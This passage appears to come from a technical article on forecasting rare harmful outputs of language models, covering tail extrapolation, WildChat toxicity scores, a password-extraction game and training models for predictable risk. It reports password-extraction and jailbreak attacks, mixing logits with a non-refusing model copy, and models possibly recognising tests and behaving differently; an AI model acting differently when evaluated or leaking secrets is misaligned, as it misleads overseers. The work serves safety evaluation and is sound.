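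Angell and colleagues' estimates for 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. Across their tests, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, with about 500 enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. But 10,000 ordinary samples cannot check estimates much lower than that, and some of theirs are as small as 5 in a trillion.

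In the Gumbel-tail method, precision in q matters most when q is large. Doubling q from 0.1 to 0.2 raises ψ by 0.36, but doubling it from one in a million raises ψ by only 0.05.

Another experiment from 2026 mixed the next-token scores (logits) of the model Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that no longer refuses requests. It measured how often various mixtures complied with a harmful prompt and extended the trend to the unmixed original. Among prompts that never succeeded in 100 tries, this method identified those that succeed at least once in 100,000 as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies. It also outperformed importance sampling. The result is more about ranking prompts than estimating each probability accurately. The method also relies on a second straight-line relationship, in the mixing proportion, and the evidence for it is again empirical.

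Both methods need access to the model's internals or token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that needs neither. The method estimates how often prompts trigger a behaviour and describes the kinds of prompt that trigger its most severe forms.

Angell and colleagues also tested forecasts on unseen prompts. They had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, which often changed q by several orders of magnitude. They then used a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the chance that the highest q in a set of new prompts would exceed a given value. The predictions matched the remaining 70% well.

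This is a much shorter extrapolation than any in the Claude tests. The deployment set is only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and a random split almost certainly puts paraphrases of every request in both. Angell and colleagues also do not fit a tail. They use the empirical distribution of the evaluation set, which gives zero probability to anything above that set's highest value. The riskiest of all the paraphrases has a 70% chance of landing in the deployment set, and if it does, the forecast gives its value zero probability.

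## Why forecasts for language models go wrong

In the misuse tests on Claude, all the prompts for a topic came from a single generator. Real users send more varied prompts, and the same straight-line forecast did worse on them. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. They took the 85,601 distinct English prompts labeled toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's reply begins with a word from a list of offensive words. For all eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes.

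Each forecast used 44 randomly drawn prompts, with 200 repetitions at every deployment size. At the size where a model's forecasts did worst, the highest probability in deployment was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not easier to forecast. Among the Gemma 3 models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest. These are worst cases from a very small evaluation set, so they don't measure how far off a forecast from 5,000 prompts would be.

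In one split, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to the 50 highest of 250 scores from Qwen3-0.6B and forecast the highest score among 2,050 other prompts. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 60. They chose this set of prompts for its large error, the ninth-largest underestimate among 40. Across 200 random splits of the same prompts, the typical error was 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30.

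### Where the error comes from

Let the error be the forecast score minus the highest score that occurs in deployment, both measured as elicitation scores ψ. Schwarzer and Niekum split it into three main terms:

error ≈ ranking noise + curvature − missing kinds of prompt.

They measure each term against the slope of the tail, which is how much the score ψ rises when prompts become e times rarer. If Z = e^ψ follows a power law, this slope is the tail index γ of Z.

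Ranking noise would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight. The fit treats the highest of 44 scores as a one-in-45 event, but in any given sample its actual probability may be one in 20 or one in 200. Ranking noise includes the upward bias of the regression line, so it is positive on average when the line uses ten scores. It averages 0.3γ for a deployment twice the size of the evaluation set, 1.5γ for one 100 times the size and 2.3γ for one 1,000 times the size. This average can turn negative if the line uses many more scores, about 80 for a deployment ten times the size of the evaluation set.

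One can remove this average error without knowing the tail. For a forecast from 44 prompts to 891, reading the line as if the deployment had only about 420 prompts removes it and also cuts the mean squared error by about 30%. The right correction depends on k. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that if one regresses log survival on the score, no single rule for placing the scores removes the average error at every k, but regressing the score on its expected log rarity does. On the toxic prompts, however, either correction would make the forecast worse, because it would lower a forecast that is already too low.

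Curvature makes the forecast too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. The smooth-tail bias of Weissman's formula is an error of this type.

When deployment includes a rare, riskier kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks, the omission can only make the forecast too low. This part of the forecast error equals the highest score among the rare prompts minus the highest score among all other prompts, or zero if that difference is negative.

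The three terms do not cover the case where a score levels off near an upper limit just above the scores in the evaluation set. The line then continues past the limit, so the forecast is too high. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect this happened with several other WildChat scores, such as reply length, when they forecast from 5,000 prompts to 50,000.

The direction of the error can change with the size of the evaluation set. For a score much like the one in the eleven-model test, with each deployment ten times larger than its evaluation set, the average error was −2.5 slopes with 1,000 evaluation prompts, +0.4 with 5,000 and +3.4 with 25,000. A developer therefore can't measure the bias once and subtract it from later forecasts made with larger sets.

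### A kind of prompt the sample lacks

Suppose that 0.01% of user prompts are of a riskier kind, such as a jailbreak template circulating in a small forum. The chance that 5,000 random test prompts include none of them is 0.9999^5000, or about 61%, while a billion queries would include about 100,000 of them.

Suppose 2% of the common prompts have an elicitation probability above one in a million, and beyond that level Z follows an exact power law with a tail index of 0.1. With k = 100, the extrapolation ratio for one prompt in a billion is 20 million, and 20 million to the power 0.1 is 5.4. Multiplying the threshold, Z = 0.072, by 5.4 gives a forecast of Z = 0.39, which is an elicitation probability of about 8%. Now suppose every prompt of the rare kind succeeds half the time.

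| In a billion queries | Forecast from the common prompts | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 8% | 50% |
| Prompts that succeed at least half the time | 0.000002 | 100,000 |
| Failures from the riskiest 2% of prompts | 250 | 50,000 |

Every number in the forecast column is correct for the common prompts, so there is no bias to correct. A sample without any rare prompts looks the same whether the rare kind succeeds half the time, never succeeds or does not exist, so any estimate computed from it will be the same in all three cases, whatever k or bias correction is used. Bootstrap intervals don't help because they resample the same common prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum likewise conclude that a larger k, different plotting positions and a generalised Pareto fit all leave this term unchanged.

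The sample limits how common an unseen kind of prompt can be, but by the rule of three, that kind could still account for up to 600,000 prompts in a billion.

Even a sample that includes a rare prompt may give a bad fit. About 30% of samples contain exactly one rare prompt. Its log-ratio to the threshold is 3.0, while the other 99 prompts in the top 100 average 0.1, so the Hill estimate rises only from 0.10 to 0.13. The fitted share of prompts that succeed at least half the time is then one in 600 billion, while the true share is one in 10,000. Reading through the scores would give a far better estimate, because one such prompt among 5,000 suggests a share of very roughly one in 5,000. The fitted line describes the rare prompts only if they fill the top k, which takes well over a million prompts when k = 100.

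### When users differ from testers

A kind of prompt can also be missing because testers never send it. If it makes up 0.01% of users' prompts and none of the testers', no number of test prompts will reveal it. Schwarzer and Niekum treat this as the extreme case of the same problem. In general, when the distribution shifts between evaluation and deployment, the error also includes the difference between the two distributions' scores at the target rarity.

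This difference can be arbitrarily large even when agreement on ordinary prompts is close. Schwarzer and Niekum prove this by starting with one score distribution and mixing in a second component with a weight of 2/N, where N is the number of deployment prompts. By shifting the second component far enough upwards, they can make the score exceeded by one prompt in N as high as they like. Yet two standard measures of the distance between the original and mixed distributions go to zero as N grows. If N is a billion, a sample of 5,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of including anything from the second component.

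It is more useful to make an assumption about the tail itself, such as that users' prompts exceed every high score at most ten times as often as test prompts do. To cover one billion user queries, one can then use Weissman's level for ten billion, which is 10^γ times as high. The factor of ten has to come from knowledge of the users, because the test scores contain no information about it.

Schwarzer and Niekum measured how a shift between evaluation and deployment prompts affects forecasts in a password game. Qwen3-0.6B's system prompt contains a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it, and each user prompt is an attempt to extract the password. The elicitation probability is the chance that the next token is the password. With 44 evaluation prompts and 891 deployment prompts from the same mix of attacks, the mean squared error was 3.08 squared orders of magnitude, so the forecast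 was typically off by a factor of about 60. When all the evaluation prompts came from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, the mean squared error rose to 13.83, a typical factor of about 5,000. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

Testing on real conversations should reduce the shift. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's method, which samples past user conversations and generates new replies with the unreleased model. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, this predicted the later failure rate better than deliberately challenging prompts did. The forecasts can still be wrong because users' conversations change over time or the test environment differs from the real one. The method also becomes imprecise when failures are very rare, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language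 Models* notes.

Some shifts depend on the model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a model may recognise hand-written or adversarial prompts as tests, so its measured elicitation probabilities might differ from those in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may apply it in new settings as it becomes more capable.

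### Training the model to be predictable

No forecasting method can recover information missing from the sample, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They take a large set of scored prompts, including rare kinds, and repeatedly split it at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. Each time, they forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error. Training can reduce this error by lowering the scores of the rare kinds until they lie near the line.

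The method could also reduce forecast error by making the model riskier. In an early version, the squared error in the password game fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

In the password game, optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a set of 44 prompts usually contains none. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 on average. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 60 before, and by a factor of less than 2 after. Training the model directly to keep the password secret and adjusting the forecasts to fit past errors each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

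The second test was a gridworld, a small navigation task in which about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. The method reduced the squared error 14-fold, but simply training the agent to collect more reward reduced it 15-fold.

Part of the gain in forecast accuracy in the password game comes from shrinking the scores rather than straightening their tail. The highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. As the scores fall, their spread can also shrink, which reduces the forecast error even if the tail is no straighter. When Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained scores to roughly their original spread in a harder version of the game, the squared error was five times larger than before training.

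Schwarzer and Niekum also tried a version that limits how far the scores can move. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the harder game and 3.2-fold on toxic WildChat prompts, and most of that gain remained after the rescaling. They do not count their first WildChat runs as evidence, because the trained models answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks.

The method must be trained on deployment-sized sets of scored prompts, so it is most useful to a developer who needs to make many later forecasts from small sets. It cannot learn from rare kinds of prompt that nobody thought to include in training, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on the kinds they had trained on. Their deployment sets were only about 20 times larger than their evaluation sets, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

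### A tail index for a score that cannot exceed 1

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how a forecast can go wrong for reasons other than missing prompts. Zhou had four open-weight models continue text from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and scored each reply with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic.

Zhou fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the highest scores by maximum likelihood, rather than the Hill estimator. This allows the fitted tail index to be zero or negative, but makes its standard error larger. For an index of 0.69 and k = 100, the standard error is about 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the Hill estimator if the tail is Pareto.

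In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the estimated tail index for one model, based on the 100 highest scores, was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.00. The fit passed a goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.61). But at d = 20 million, the ratio in the billion-query example, Weissman's formula gives a level 52 times the threshold at the lower end of this interval and 21 million times the threshold at the upper end, a difference of about 400,000-fold. The generalised Pareto formula, with its scale held fixed, still gives excesses over the threshold that differ about 100,000-fold between the two ends.

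Neither range makes sense for a probability. Even if the threshold were a toxicity score of only 0.001, the upper end of the Weissman range would be about 21,000.

With 30,000 prompts, the estimate was 0.91 and the interval ran from 0.82 to 0.99. The larger sample made the estimate more precise, but no more usable for a score with a ceiling. For this reason, *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) allows only indices of zero or below when it fits the tail of similarity scores in a search system.

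Zhou solves this by fitting the tail of the log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which have no upper limit. With the top 1% of replies, the same model's index was −0.004 (interval −0.13 to 0.11), and the fit passed the test for all four models.

An index near zero on this scale suggests that the log-odds have a roughly exponential tail, in which case the odds follow a power law, just as an exponential tail in ψ implies a power law in Z. Weissman's formula may therefore still apply to the odds, and its forecasts of them always convert back to probabilities below 1. A power law in the odds may also explain the estimate of 0.91, because small probabilities are nearly equal to their odds and so appear to follow a power law too, until they approach 1.

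The ceiling also makes the estimate depend heavily on the threshold. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four models, the index of the raw scores was 1.21 for the top 5% of replies and −1.01 for the top 1%. In that top 1%, 14% of the scores were above 0.9.

Chance can produce misleading results on either scale. In the pilot, adding noise to the model's input seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. On the log-odds scale, Zhou compared every pair of models at five thresholds. One pair differed clearly, by 0.14, but only at one threshold. The index of one model in that pair varied across thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.17.

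Zhou also scored the replies by their improbability under another language model. The generalised Pareto distribution did not fit these scores for any model. Zhou's highest-scoring examples include computer code, website boilerplate and stray end markers, so the tail seems to mix several kinds of text.

The study covers one set of prompts and four models, and Zhou chose the log-odds scale and the final threshold after seeing the data. The study is good evidence that these errors happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen with other scores.

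### Checks before extrapolating

The two studies suggest the following checks for a developer with 5,000 scored prompts.

1. Put a bounded score on a scale without an upper limit before fitting the tail. For Weissman's formula, that means the odds or Z, not the probability itself.
2. Calculate the interval for the target level or probability, not just for the tail index. By Zhou's formula, telling apart two indices near zero that differ by 0.1 takes at least 1,570 observations above the threshold in each sample, for an 80% chance of success. At d = 20 million, a difference of 0.1 still changes Weissman's level by a factor of 5.4.
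3. Choose a range of thresholds in advance and report the estimates for all of them. Zhou accepts an index if it changes by less than 0.05 when the share of observations above the threshold moves by two percentage points. That tolerance is too loose for distant targets, since a change of 0.05 at d = 20 million multiplies the level by 2.3.
4. Test the fit, but don't rely on a pass. The pilot passed with an interval too wide to be of any use.
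5. Read the highest-scoring prompts and sort the whole sample into kinds. A standard estimate, due to Good and Turing, puts the share of future prompts from unseen kinds at the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by n. Twelve such kinds among 5,000 prompts suggest a share of 0.24%, or 2.4 million prompts in a billion.
6. Make forecasts within the sample, for example from 250 prompts to the other 4,750, and repeat this over many random splits. This can reveal a curved tail, or a risky kind that makes up 0.1% of prompts, but probably not one that makes up 0.01%.
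7. Compare the test scores with scores from real use, at every level of rarity that both samples reach. After release, repeat the forecast as queries come in, which Jones and colleagues suggest as a form of monitoring.

The first six checks can miss a risky kind of prompt that is absent from the sample, so a developer also has to search for it. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* starts from random prompts, keeps those with the most severe replies, generates variations on them and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives the probability that a random prompt reaches the final level of severity. If each round keeps a tenth, three rounds reach a one-in-1,000 event. However, the random prompts come from an artificial distribution over strings of tokens, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate failure rates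 in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum also caution that deliberately producing many severe failures can be dangerous, even during an evaluation.
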